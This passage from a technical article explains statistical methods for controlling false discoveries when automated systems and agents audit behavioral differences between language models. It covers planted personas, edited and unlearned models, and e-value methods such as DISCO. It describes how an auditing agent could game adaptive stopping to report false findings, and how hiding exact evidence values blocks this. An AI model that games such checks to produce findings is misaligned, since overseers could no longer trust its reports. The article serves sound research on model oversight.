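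The batch of hypotheses was not completely fixed in advance, because after every ten provisional passes the system prompted the describer to look for differences it had not already covered. The system still tested each hypothesis on held-out answers from its own cluster that had not contributed to the earlier results, so the effect on the error rate is probably small.

### Planted personas

Pope and colleagues tested whether the system could find a known difference by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the same model instructed to adopt a persona, such as a Hindu or someone interested in acquiring power. They ran this test four times for each of 36 personas. In each run, the system wrote one hypothesis for each of the 35 clusters of prompts that were not about that run's persona.

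On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed. Their mean AUC was 0.94 within their own cluster and 0.88 on the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the hypotheses from about 65% of the clusters named the planted persona, and at least one did so in every run. On a sample of 60 hypotheses, Gemini agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 77% of the time.

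So about a third of the hypotheses were wrong or incomplete, even though there was certainly a difference to describe. They typically described related but less specific traits. Results also varied by persona. 88% of clusters revealed a wish to influence the world, but only 10% revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

The experiment is good evidence of power to detect large differences. It can't measure the false discovery rate, because the two models differed in every run, and a system that passed every hypothesis would have scored 35 out of 35.

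### Three altered models

Pope and colleagues then examined three models that other researchers might want to audit: a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 (distillation), a Llama model with ten edited facts, and the model trained to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The table gives averages over three runs, with AUCs only for the hypotheses that passed.

| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses | Passed | AUC, own cluster | AUC, other clusters |
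|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Ten edited facts | Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

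(The paper's text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts for distillation, which would mean that 25 of 15 hypotheses passed.)

The unlearned model had the fewest findings even though its tests were the most sensitive. The verifier scored 400 answers per hypothesis for that model, compared with 200 for the edited model and 120 for the distilled one.

The results for the edited model show why a company might want this kind of search. On a standard benchmark, which measures how likely a model is to agree with Persona's statements, the average change was only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the validated hypotheses described a model that digressed into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had given Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the city where a man was living when he died. On Persona, however, the number of hypotheses that passed had a standard deviation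 of 12 across runs, so a company could get a much longer or shorter list if it ran the system again.

The choice of batch affected the unlearning result. With ten passes on BOLD, the limit for the tenth was 10/50 × 0.05 = 0.01, or an AUC of about 0.567. If the researchers had pooled all 200 hypotheses, the limit at rank ten would have been 0.0025, or an AUC of about 0.581. The weakest hypotheses to pass on BOLD had AUCs of about 0.57, so some of the ten would have failed, and each failure would have lowered the limit for the rest.

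The TruthfulQA figures need more caution. Each cluster has only about 54 prompts, so the 400 answers scored per hypothesis included several to the same prompt, which can make the p-values too small.

### No findings on the personality prompts

The Persona list for the unlearned model was empty in all three runs, which Pope and colleagues take as evidence that the system doesn't invent differences. The describer wrote 135 unsupported hypotheses per run, but the testing kept them out of the report. If none were real, about seven per run would have passed an uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

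Three empty lists are weak evidence about the error rate, though. If the system wrongly reported something in 20% of batches with no real differences, four times the intended rate, it would still produce three empty lists in a row about half the time.

The empty lists also don't show that unlearning left the model's personality unchanged. A hypothesis would need a true AUC of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of passing as the only discovery in a batch of 135. The validated hypotheses on BOLD averaged 0.588, and a difference of that size in a single Persona category would have had less than a 40% chance of passing.

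The average AUC of all the Persona hypotheses was 0.50, which makes it unlikely that many of them correctly described small differences. The describer may still have missed a difference or described it badly. On TruthfulQA, the average was 0.47, slightly below the roughly 0.50 expected from a verifier with no information. The paper explains that the describer sometimes worded these hypotheses ambiguously, so the verifier could tell the models apart but assigned them the wrong way round. Because the test was one-sided, a real difference described backwards failed just as a nonexistent one would.

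## Correlated and near-duplicate hypotheses

A describer that reads 25 batches of answers from the same two models will report some differences repeatedly. If B hedges more than A, the company's 200 hypotheses may include "B hedges more", "B qualifies its claims" and "B avoids definite statements". All three tests use the same 500 pairs, so their results tend to be positively correlated. This calls into question whether the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is valid here, since its original proof covers only independent tests. The overlap also makes the findings hard to count, because a list of 40 findings may describe one behavior.

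### Does the correction still hold?

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and also under a form of positive dependence called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS requires that a stronger result for a hypothesis with no real effect never makes strong results for the other hypotheses less likely. One-sided tests on large samples meet this condition if the test statistic for each hypothesis with no real effect is not negatively correlated with any other test statistic. Paraphrases of the same hypothesis meet it easily because their test statistics rise and fall together.

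A describer may also write opposites, such as "B hedges more" and "B gives firmer answers", whose results correlate negatively. The proof then no longer applies, although the FDR may still be on target. Suppose a batch consists of two exact opposites and the versions don't differ. The one-sided p-values add up to 1, so they can't both be small, and the company reports something only if one of them is 0.025 or less. The chance of that is 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, the intended rate. The worst possible dependence between two hypotheses would raise it to 7.5%. For that to happen, both p-values would have to fall between 0.025 and 0.05 whenever one did, and one would have to be above 0.05 whenever the other was below 0.025. Real tests of model behavior are unlikely to produce this pattern.

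The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. It divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of hypotheses. For 200 hypotheses, this sum is about 5.9.

| Rank of the p-value (200 hypotheses, 5% target) | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
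| 1 | 0.00025 | 0.00004 | 0.00025 |
| 6 | 0.0015 | 0.00026 | 0.00025 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.00085 | 0.00025 |

Benjamini–Yekutieli is stricter than Bonferroni until the sixth rank, even though Bonferroni also holds under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. In the earlier batch with 20 real differences, Benjamini–Yekutieli would find about two of them, compared with about three for Bonferroni and six or seven for Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Yekutieli makes sense only for a company that expects a long list of findings. The e-value correction that Madras and colleagues used is also valid under any dependence.

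Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable default for one-sided tests of a describer's hypotheses, but positive dependence makes the number of false discoveries less predictable. If all 200 hypotheses paraphrased one false claim, the procedure would yield no discoveries 95% of the time and 200 false ones the other 5%. The FDR would be 5%, but that average would not reassure anyone who received the 200 false discoveries.

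### Fifty discoveries, eleven claims

Suppose the company reports 50 discoveries, of which five, or 10%, are false. Of the 45 true discoveries, 40 describe the same behavior in different words, so the list contains only six distinct true claims. If the five false ones are all different, merging the paraphrases leaves 11 claims, of which five, or 45%, are false.

The describer tends to paraphrase true claims more often than false ones because a real difference recurs across batches, whereas a chance pattern usually appears in only one. These paraphrases increase the denominator of the FDR without adding new information.

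Near-duplicates also make it easier for false hypotheses to pass. Suppose 40 of the 200 hypotheses paraphrase one obvious difference and the other 160 are false and independent. The 40 tiny p-values raise the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the next hypothesis from 0.00025 to about 0.01, so between one and two false hypotheses will pass on average. The FDR is only 4% if each sentence is counted separately, but a typical list makes one true claim and one or two false ones. If the 40 paraphrases were merged before testing, the limit for the next hypothesis would be about 0.0006, and the FDR over distinct claims would stay below 5%.

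Real systems produce lists of correlated or near-duplicate hypotheses. In the planted-persona test by Pope and colleagues, one added instruction led to nearly 35 validated hypotheses per run. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists differences between current models. One of its hypotheses about Grok-4 concerns polite offers of further help, and another concerns requests for more context with phrases like "let me know". The measured differences between Grok-4 and GPT-5 are almost the same for both hypotheses, at 46.3 and 45.6. A closing line such as "Let me know if you want more detail" could count toward both.

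### Merging by wording

The simplest way to merge hypotheses is to convert each one into an embedding and group those with similar embeddings. This assumes that similar sentences make the same claim. "B recommends seeing a doctor more often" and "B recommends seeing a doctor less often" contradict each other, but this method may merge them because they differ by only one word. It may also separate "B hedges more" from "B says 'perhaps' more often", even when the same answers support both. A language model would probably avoid the first mistake, but it would need the answers themselves to avoid the second.

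Pope and colleagues also try to prevent duplicates. Their system groups the existing hypotheses by embedding similarity and picks the one nearest the center of each group, up to five in all. A language model summarizes the themes of the selected hypotheses, and the system then prompts the describer to look for something else.

They tested this instruction on the Persona prompts by comparing results with and without it, using describers that read 10, 20 or 30 answers from each model. For the distilled model, an average of 126 of the 135 hypotheses passed without the instruction and 114 passed with it. For the model with ten edited facts, an average of 24 passed without it and 15 passed with it. The hypotheses written with the instruction shared slightly fewer words, but that is weak evidence that they described more behaviors, since a describer can restate an old finding in new words. The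 instruction also steers the describer away from the differences that are easiest to confirm.

### Merging by the verifier's scores

The verifier may give the same verdicts for two hypotheses that share no words. Pope and colleagues use this to shorten their list after validation.

1. They draw a shared set of held-out answers from all the clusters of prompts, half from each model.
2. The verifier scores every answer under every validated hypothesis, which gives each hypothesis a list of scores.
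3. A program computes the correlation between each two lists.
4. A clustering algorithm uses the correlations to sort the hypotheses into three to eight groups, with an average of at least three hypotheses per group.
5. Within each group, the program keeps the half that correlates best with the rest and displays the hypothesis with the highest AUC.

The method assumes that hypotheses with similar scores describe the same behavior. This assumption fails when two different behaviors occur together. If B's short answers are also its rude ones, "B is shorter" and "B is ruder" will get similar scores, and the report may display only the first.

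Scores can also correlate only because both hypotheses separate the models. Suppose two hypotheses' scores are uncorrelated within each model's answers, but each hypothesis has an AUC of 0.88, the average that the planted-persona hypotheses reached on other clusters. If the scores follow bell curves, their correlation over the mixed set will be about 0.4, compared with about 0.12 if the AUCs were 0.70. The company can avoid this by computing the correlations separately for each model's answers and averaging them.

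The limit of eight groups keeps the list readable, but it can hide unusual findings. The distilled model had about 146 validated hypotheses per run over the three prompt collections, so each displayed hypothesis represented at least 18 on average. A lone hypothesis about deception would probably be grouped with hypotheses on other topics, and the rule that favors typical members would then drop it. An auditor should therefore also read the full list, which Pope and colleagues publish.

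### Merging before or after the test

If the company wants to report an FDR for behaviors, it has to group the hypotheses before it looks at the held-out results. It can run the verifier on discovery answers, group hypotheses with similar scores, choose one from each group, and test only those on the held-out set. Benjamini–Hochberg then counts each group once.

Choosing the sentence with the smallest held-out p-value would undo the correction. In a group of ten false hypotheses, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.05 or less is 40% if the tests are independent. The chance is lower for close paraphrases, but still above 5%. If the company wants to test every sentence, it can multiply the smallest p-value in each group by the number of sentences in the group, then apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the groups. A pass means at least one sentence in the group is true, but not necessarily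 the one with the smallest p-value.

The company can merge sentences after testing if it used Bonferroni. If every sentence on the list is true, merging them can't create a false claim, provided the merged wording claims no more than the originals did. The 5% limit on the chance of any false discovery therefore also applies to the merged behaviors. The company can also merge after Benjamini–Hochberg if it does so only to make the list easier to read, as Pope and colleagues do. It should then describe its 5% as an FDR over sentences.

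### Testing every hypothesis in one regression

Another approach requires each hypothesis to add something the others don't. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) uses it to evaluate HypotheSAEs, a system that looks for text features that predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, turns each text's embedding into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A regression selects 20 features that predict the outcome, and GPT-4o describes each one after reading texts in which it is strongly or weakly active.

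For the test, GPT-4o-mini decides whether each of the 20 descriptions fits each held-out text, and a regression then uses all the verdicts together:

predicted outcome = b₀ + b₁ × verdict 1 + b₂ × verdict 2 + … + b₂₀ × verdict 20.

For yes/no outcomes, the formula predicts the log-odds. In the company's case, the outcome would be whether B wrote the answer. A hypothesis passes if its coefficient differs from zero with a p-value below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025.

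On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. HypotheSAEs probably benefits from selecting its features with a similar regression on the training data, which tends to leave out features that repeat others.

The same test can show whether a finding adds to what people already know. An earlier study had identified 300 phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about congressional speeches. Of these, 33 passed, and 28 of the 33 still passed when the regression included counts of those phrases.

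Near-duplicates can eliminate each other in a regression, however. If two hypotheses are equally good predictors and their verdicts have a correlation of r, then

z in the joint regression = z when tested alone × √[(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)],

where z is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. With a z of 5 each and a correlation of 0.95, both drop to 0.8 and fail. The regression can't tell which of the two deserves the credit, so a real behavior disappears from the report. To prevent this, the company can merge close paraphrases first, or test whether the whole group improves the prediction.

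When the correlation is lower, both hypotheses can pass. At a correlation of 0.6, two hypotheses that each have a z of 10 alone still each have a z of 5 in the joint regression. Verifier errors can produce this result even when both hypotheses describe the same behavior, because two imperfect measurements of it are more informative than one. Among the 15 headline hypotheses that passed, one concerns references to being surprised or shocked and another concerns surprising actions or outcomes, which a marketing team might well count as one finding.

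### Twenty findings from one difference in length

Suppose B's answers are longer than A's in 400 of the 500 held-out pairs. The describer has written 20 hypotheses, including "B is more thorough", "B is more cautious" and "B shows more empathy". For each of them the verifier picks the longer answer 70% of the time, whichever version wrote it. It therefore picks B in

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs.

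That is 5.4 standard errors above 50%, with a p-value of about 4 in 100 million. Nearly all 20 hypotheses will pass, even after a Bonferroni correction, because the difference in length is real.

The company can separate the pairs in which B's answer is longer from those in which A's is longer. In this example, B wins 70% of the first set and 30% of the second, which average 50% when weighted equally, so the versions no longer differ. A regression that includes length makes a similar adjustment for all the hypotheses at once. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) makes the adjustment earlier, by having HypotheSAEs account for the researcher's chosen variables when it selects features.

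These adjustments can also remove a genuine finding, such as that B adds more warnings, which make its answers longer. It helps to include "B's answers are longer" in every batch and verify it with a program that counts words. If the 20 other hypotheses correlate strongly with the word count and fail once the regression includes it, the report should lead with length. It can mention that B also seems more thorough, but not as a separate discovery.

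### Knockoffs

Knockoffs also test whether each variable adds to the others, but they aim to control the FDR. For each original variable, such as the verdicts on one hypothesis, a program generates a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other variables. It does so without using the outcome, so the copy can't carry any information about the outcome beyond what the originals contain. A regression then includes both sets, and each variable gets the score

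W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

If a variable adds nothing, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many large positive ones are due to chance. For a target FDR of q, the method selects every variable with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold at which

(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) ÷ number of variables with W ≥ t ≤ q.

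The numerator is at least 1, so a target of 10% requires at least ten discoveries. Otherwise the method reports nothing, which would make it a poor choice for a company that expects only three or four real changes.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to Pythia-70M, a small language model. It took the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's internal activity, and looked for those that predicted whether a movie review was positive. On 4,096 sentences, with a 10% target, the method selected 129 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative scores.

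Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the features carry no signal relevant to the task, but a feature can also go unselected because it duplicates another or because the test lacks power. He also suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but controlling the FDR doesn't guarantee that limit for any single list. The experiment used one model and one random seed, and it had no known answers to check the selection against.

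The guarantee requires knowing the joint distribution of the original variables. Enkhbayar generated knockoffs as if the features followed a multivariate normal distribution, although a sparse feature is zero for many texts. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of inputs. Yes/no verdicts would not fit a normal distribution any better.

Near-duplicates are a particular problem for knockoffs. With the construction in this study, one pair of features with a correlation of 0.95 would force every knockoff to have a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original, assuming all features have the same variance. The method could then hardly tell originals from knockoffs, so one pair of paraphrases could weaken the tests of all 200 hypotheses.

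### Resampling and a fixed list of concepts

The Bonferroni correction sets a threshold strict enough for the case where each of the 200 hypotheses is a separate chance of a false positive. If many are paraphrases, a permutation test can set a less strict threshold by measuring how correlated their results are.

1. For each held-out pair, the program tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels A and B, and applies the same swap to all 200 hypotheses.
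2. It recomputes the 200 test statistics and records the largest.
3. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed as the threshold.

Each swap applies to all the hypotheses at once, so the shuffled data keep the correlations between them. If the 200 hypotheses were exact copies of 11 independent claims, the threshold would correspond to a p-value of about 0.0047, compared with 0.00025 under Bonferroni. The method assumes that if the versions didn't differ, either would be equally likely to have written either answer in a pair. Because it doesn't merge hypotheses, it can't wrongly remove a finding as a duplicate, but it leaves the paraphrases on the list.

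*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses a related resampling method to test about 10,000 text concepts at once. For example, an economist might want to know how a piece of information changes people's answers to an open question. A language model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder processes each answer and records which of the 10,000 features are active. The tests compare how often each feature is active in answers from people who received the information and people who didn't. Because the list of features existed before the experiment, the researcher can use all the answers for testing instead of setting some aside to discover features.

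If the information affected 100 of the concepts and the tests found all 100, about 83% of the discoveries at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would still be false. Carlson considers limiting the chance of even one false discovery too conservative for exploration, so his method limits the chance of k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. He proves that this limit holds in large samples even when there are far more concepts than answers, without assuming any particular form of dependence. He reports that the method reproduced findings from earlier economics papers and added new ones.

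Like Bonferroni's, this limit still holds after merging, because merging fewer than k false concepts can't produce k false claims. But it may not be very informative by then. If k is 10 and the method reports 60 concepts, the limit allows up to nine false ones, or 15% of the list. If the 60 merge into 12 claims, nine of those could be false. Carlson acknowledges that the features overlap somewhat. A fixed list also can't reveal a behavior it has no feature for.

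The p-values apply to features, which have no names at the time of the test. A language model describes the significant ones afterwards, and a further test on held-out texts measures how well each description fits. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much a poor description can matter. Let the separation of a feature be the difference in the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts where it is active and texts where it is not, ignoring the sign, and define the separation of a description in the same way. Then

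|separation of description − separation of feature| ≤ (1 − the lower of precision and recall) ÷ (the lower of the shares of texts without the feature and without the description).

Suppose version B wrote 65% of the answers in which a feature is active and 35% of the rest, a separation of 30 points. If the feature and its description each apply to 10% of answers, and precision and recall are both 90%, the description's separation can differ from the feature's by at most 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 points, so it must be at least 19 points. If precision and recall are only 60%, the difference can be as large as 44 points, and the description may not distinguish the versions at all.

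## Searches that choose the next test from earlier results

Benjamini–Hochberg and the other corrections described so far need a complete list of hypotheses before testing begins. An agent auditing a model usually has no such list. It proposes a hypothesis, sends the target model some prompts, reads the answers and decides what to propose next. Each result can help the agent choose a better hypothesis, but choosing hypotheses this way makes ordinary p-values unreliable.

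In these searches, the number of tests depends on the results. Suppose versions A and B don't differ, and the agent tests one hypothesis after another at a threshold of 0.05 until one passes. It will always end with a false finding, after 20 tests on average. The amount of data can depend on the results too. If the agent checks a single false hypothesis after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 pairs, and stops once the p-value is 0.05 or less, the hypothesis will pass about one time in eight instead of one time in 20.

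### How a held-out set wears out

Testing every hypothesis on the same held-out answers creates another problem, because the agent learns something about those answers from each test. Suppose again that A and B don't differ, and that the agent tests 100 unrelated features on the same 500 pairs. It then combines the results into a 101st hypothesis, that B's answers show more of the features on which B was ahead and fewer of the others. B's answer will fit this description better in about 64% of those 500 pairs, with a p-value below one in a billion, but in only half of new pairs. A Bonferroni correction for 101 tests would not prevent this error, because the agent based the last hypothesis on the held-out answers themselves.

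*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a reusable held-out set. The analyst can use the discovery data freely but can access the held-out data only through an algorithm that checks hypotheses. The algorithm keeps the held-out set reusable by limiting how much its replies reveal about the data. The paper measures this by the length of the shortest description of all the replies.

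For example, suppose an agent's 21st hypothesis depends on 20 replies, each "pass" or "fail". About a million sequences of replies are possible, and each could lead to a different 21st hypothesis. But if the algorithm stops replying after a third pass, an agent that reaches its 21st hypothesis has seen at most two passes, which leaves only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible sequences. The agent could therefore have written at most 211 different 21st hypotheses, so a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 ÷ 211, or about 0.00024, is strict enough.

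The held-out set still becomes less reliable with reuse, but more slowly. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) states that the number of bad hypotheses a reusable held-out set can handle grows with the square of its size, and proposes an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers. A reusable held-out set makes most sense for data that nobody can add to, such as a fixed set of user complaints. An agent with access to the target model can instead test each hypothesis on new answers, but it then needs a measure of evidence that allows it to stop at any time.

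### Evidence as winnings from a bet

One such measure is the e-value, which works like the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. In the hedging example, suppose someone starts with $1 and bets 20% of her current money on B, at even odds, for each decided pair. Her money grows by 20% if the verifier picks B and shrinks by 20% if it picks A. If the null hypothesis is true, her gains and losses balance on average, so her expected total is $1 whenever she stops.

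That total is an e-value, because it is never negative and its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that her total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often she looks. After 190 verdicts for B and 140 for A, she has

1.2¹⁹⁰ × 0.8¹⁴⁰ ≈ $30,

which is enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. She could also have stopped the first time her total reached $20.

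Allowing a test to stop early weakens the evidence it provides. *E-values* (2019) shows that the best general way to convert an e-value into a p-value is to divide 1 by it. That gives 0.033 here, much weaker evidence than the ordinary p-value of 0.0035.

Agents usually run standard tests, which produce p-values. The following formula converts a p-value into an e-value:

E = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody chooses in advance.

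The formula is valid because its average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is exactly 1, and when the null hypothesis is true, p-values are either spread evenly over that range or lean toward the high end. A smaller κ makes the formula's value larger for very small p-values and smaller for large ones.

| p-value | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
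| 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 50 |

With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. If a second round on new answers also gives 0.01, the two e-values multiply to 25, as if the bettor had put her first winnings on the second bet. A second-round p-value of 1 would instead have cut the total to 2.5. The agent can also change κ between rounds. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) studies how to choose the conversion for each round, which is valid as long as the choice uses only earlier data.

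If the agent had committed to exactly two rounds in advance, it could have combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which gives about 0.001 for two results of 0.01. The e-value of 25 corresponds to a p-value of 0.04. An agent should therefore use e-values only when it needs to decide as it goes. A company with a fixed list and a fixed number of outputs would only lose power by using them.

### Benjamini–Hochberg with e-values

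Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and compares each with a bar:

bar at rank k = number of hypotheses ÷ (target FDR × k).

It then finds the smallest e-value that meets its threshold and reports that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Suppose the target is 10%, the four largest e-values are 120, 105, 70 and 45, and all the others are below 10.

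| Rank | e-value | Bar if 20 hypotheses count | Bar if 50 hypotheses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 200 | 500 |
| 2 | 105 | 100 | 250 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 | 166.7 |
| 4 | 45 | 50 | 125 |

With 20 hypotheses, the third e-value meets its threshold, so the company reports three findings. If it had planned to test 50 hypotheses but tested only 20, e-BH would still set the thresholds for 50, and the company would report no findings.

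Unlike the original procedure, e-BH controls the FDR however the hypotheses depend on one another. The proof is short enough to give here, in the form used by *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022). Let K be the number of hypotheses, α the target and R the number reported. Every reported hypothesis has an e-value of at least K ÷ (αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false discovery adds 1/R to the false share of the list, and therefore

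false share ≤ (α/K) × sum of the e-values of all hypotheses whose null is true.

Each e-value in that sum has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most α. The argument holds even if the tests are dependent, but K must be fixed, because otherwise K and the e-values could vary together.

This robustness also reduces power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual FDR of e-BH is often far below the target, so the procedure misses true findings it could have reported while staying within the target. Wang and Ramdas describe a "boosted" version that first multiplies the e-values by a factor, which can be used when enough is known about how they behave under the null hypothesis.

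### Correcting an existing search

Madras and colleagues applied these tools to language models. They define a behavior discovery algorithm as a procedure that takes a target model, a query budget and a family of hypotheses, queries the model within that budget, and returns the null hypotheses it rejects. The company's fixed list would fit this definition, and so would an agent that invents each hypothesis after reading the last batch of answers.

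Their first proposal wraps any existing search method. The method uses half the query budget to search as usual and returns a list of hypotheses, up to a preset maximum length. The other half goes to new queries, divided equally among the listed hypotheses. With a budget of 900 queries and ten hypotheses, each would get 45 new queries. Each hypothesis gets a p-value from its new queries, the formula converts it into an e-value, and e-BH selects the findings.

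Since the tests use only new answers, they remain valid however the search is run. The drawbacks are that half the queries no longer help the search, and that the bars depend on the list's maximum length even if the method returns fewer hypotheses.

### DISCO

Their second proposal, DISCO, searches and tests at the same time and sets its thresholds according to the number of hypotheses it actually tested. It repeats the first six steps below until the budget runs out.

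1. A language model, the selector, either proposes a new hypothesis or returns to one that is still open.
2. If the hypothesis is new, the agent fixes its statistical test, direction and baseline rate. Later rounds reuse them.
3. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of new prompts. This model sees the hypothesis and the prompts already used for it, but no answers.
4. The target model answers, a program or another model labels the answers, and the test produces a p-value.
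5. DISCO converts the p-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running e-value by the result.
6. DISCO freezes the hypothesis, so that the selector can't return to it, if its e-value has reached a ceiling or it has had its maximum number of rounds. In the main experiments, the ceiling was 50 and the maximum was three rounds.
7. At the end, e-BH selects the findings.

Counting the hypotheses only after the search ends is risky, because an agent could stop as soon as a result passes the threshold. Suppose none of its hypotheses is true. On the first, it makes a $1 bet that pays $10 with probability 1/10 and nothing otherwise. On the second, it makes a $1 bet that pays $20 with probability 1/20, and so on, until it wins. Every bet is fair, so every payout is a valid e-value. At a 10% target, the threshold is 10 for one hypothesis and 20 for two, so a win on either the first or the second hypothesis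 meets the threshold for the number tested so far. The same holds for later hypotheses, so the agent can always report its win, and it has a 31% chance of winning within 20 hypotheses.

DISCO prevents this by hiding the exact e-values from the selector. At the start of each round, the selector's context contains only the earlier hypotheses, the number of rounds each has had, and a coarse bin for each e-value. The experiments used three bins: below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, and 50 or more. Differences within a bin can't influence what the agent does next, so the proof can treat the number of hypotheses as fixed once the bins are known. The remaining danger is that a false hypothesis reaches the top bin by luck.

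The first guarantee holds before the search starts:

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H.

E_A is the expected e-value of a false hypothesis that has stayed below the ceiling, in the worst case over the number of rounds. P_H is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling. Both come from simulation. K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the budget could cover. For a 5% target, up to 30 hypotheses, three rounds each, κ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 200, the bound is 0.05 × 1.00 + 30 × 0.00006, or about 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, it is 0.05 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.0026, or about 12%. A finer calculation that accounts for the query budget lowers the second figure to 6.8%. The company can run e-BH at a stricter level to bring the bound down to 5%.

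The second guarantee uses the results of the run. Suppose DISCO tested 20 hypotheses with κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, and eight reached the ceiling. If none of those eight is false, only the other 12 could be, and their expected e-values are at most 0.75 each. The FDR is then at most α × (12 × 0.75 ÷ 20), or 0.45α. The company could therefore run e-BH at a level of 22% and still meet a 10% FDR target. However, there is a chance of up to about 20 × 0.0026, or 5.2%, that some false hypothesis reached the ceiling, in which case this bound doesn't apply.

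In the experiments, the chance that the guarantee fails averaged 4.1% on text tasks and 2.3% on image tasks. Madras and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding about 97% of the time. Including the runs where it fails raises the bound on the overall FDR for text tasks from 10% to about 14%.

### Tasks and verification

The experiments covered five tasks.

- Word Count asked for which dishes Gemini 3.5 Flash writes a shorter recipe in English than in French more than 10% of the time.
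- Hedging asked on which contested topics GPT-4o-mini answers without any hedging words more than a third of the time.
- Cats looked for prompts that make an image model draw orange cats when nobody has specified a color.
- Handedness looked for activities that an image model tends to show people doing with their right hand.
- Symmetry gave an image model half a pattern and asked when it completes the other half with more or less than 90% accuracy.

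Three agents searched on Word Count, which makes seven settings in all. Budgets ranged from 400 to 900 queries, and the target FDR was 10%.

Nobody has a complete list of these models' true behaviors, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate every reported hypothesis with 100 new queries. A fresh agent ran the test, with instructions to try to disprove the hypothesis as well as prove it. They counted a hypothesis as a true discovery if its new p-value was below 0.05. One claim that failed, from GPT-image-2's description of itself, was that its accuracy fell below 90% on dense patterns and dark backgrounds. The model completed 99 of the 100 test patterns correctly.

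A true hypothesis can also fail to replicate, so the share of failures tends to overstate the FDR. The Storey estimator reduces this problem by looking only at large p-values:

estimated FDR = number of p-values above 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × number of hypotheses reported), up to a maximum of 1.

If a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is above 0.5 half the time, whereas a real behavior rarely produces such a large p-value. Doubling the number of replication p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates how many reported hypotheses are false. Suppose six of 40 reported hypotheses are false and the replication has 80% power for the other 34. About three p-values will be above 0.5, so the Storey estimate of the FDR will be about 15%, which is correct. Counting every failed replication as a false hypothesis would give an FDR of about 31%, because 12 or 13 hypotheses will fail to replicate.

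The estimator has its own weaknesses. If the six false hypotheses had the direction backwards, all six p-values would be close to 1, and the estimate would be 30%. The estimate is also crude for short lists, and many of the corrected lists were short. For a single hypothesis with no real effect, the estimate is 0 half the time.

### False and true discoveries by method

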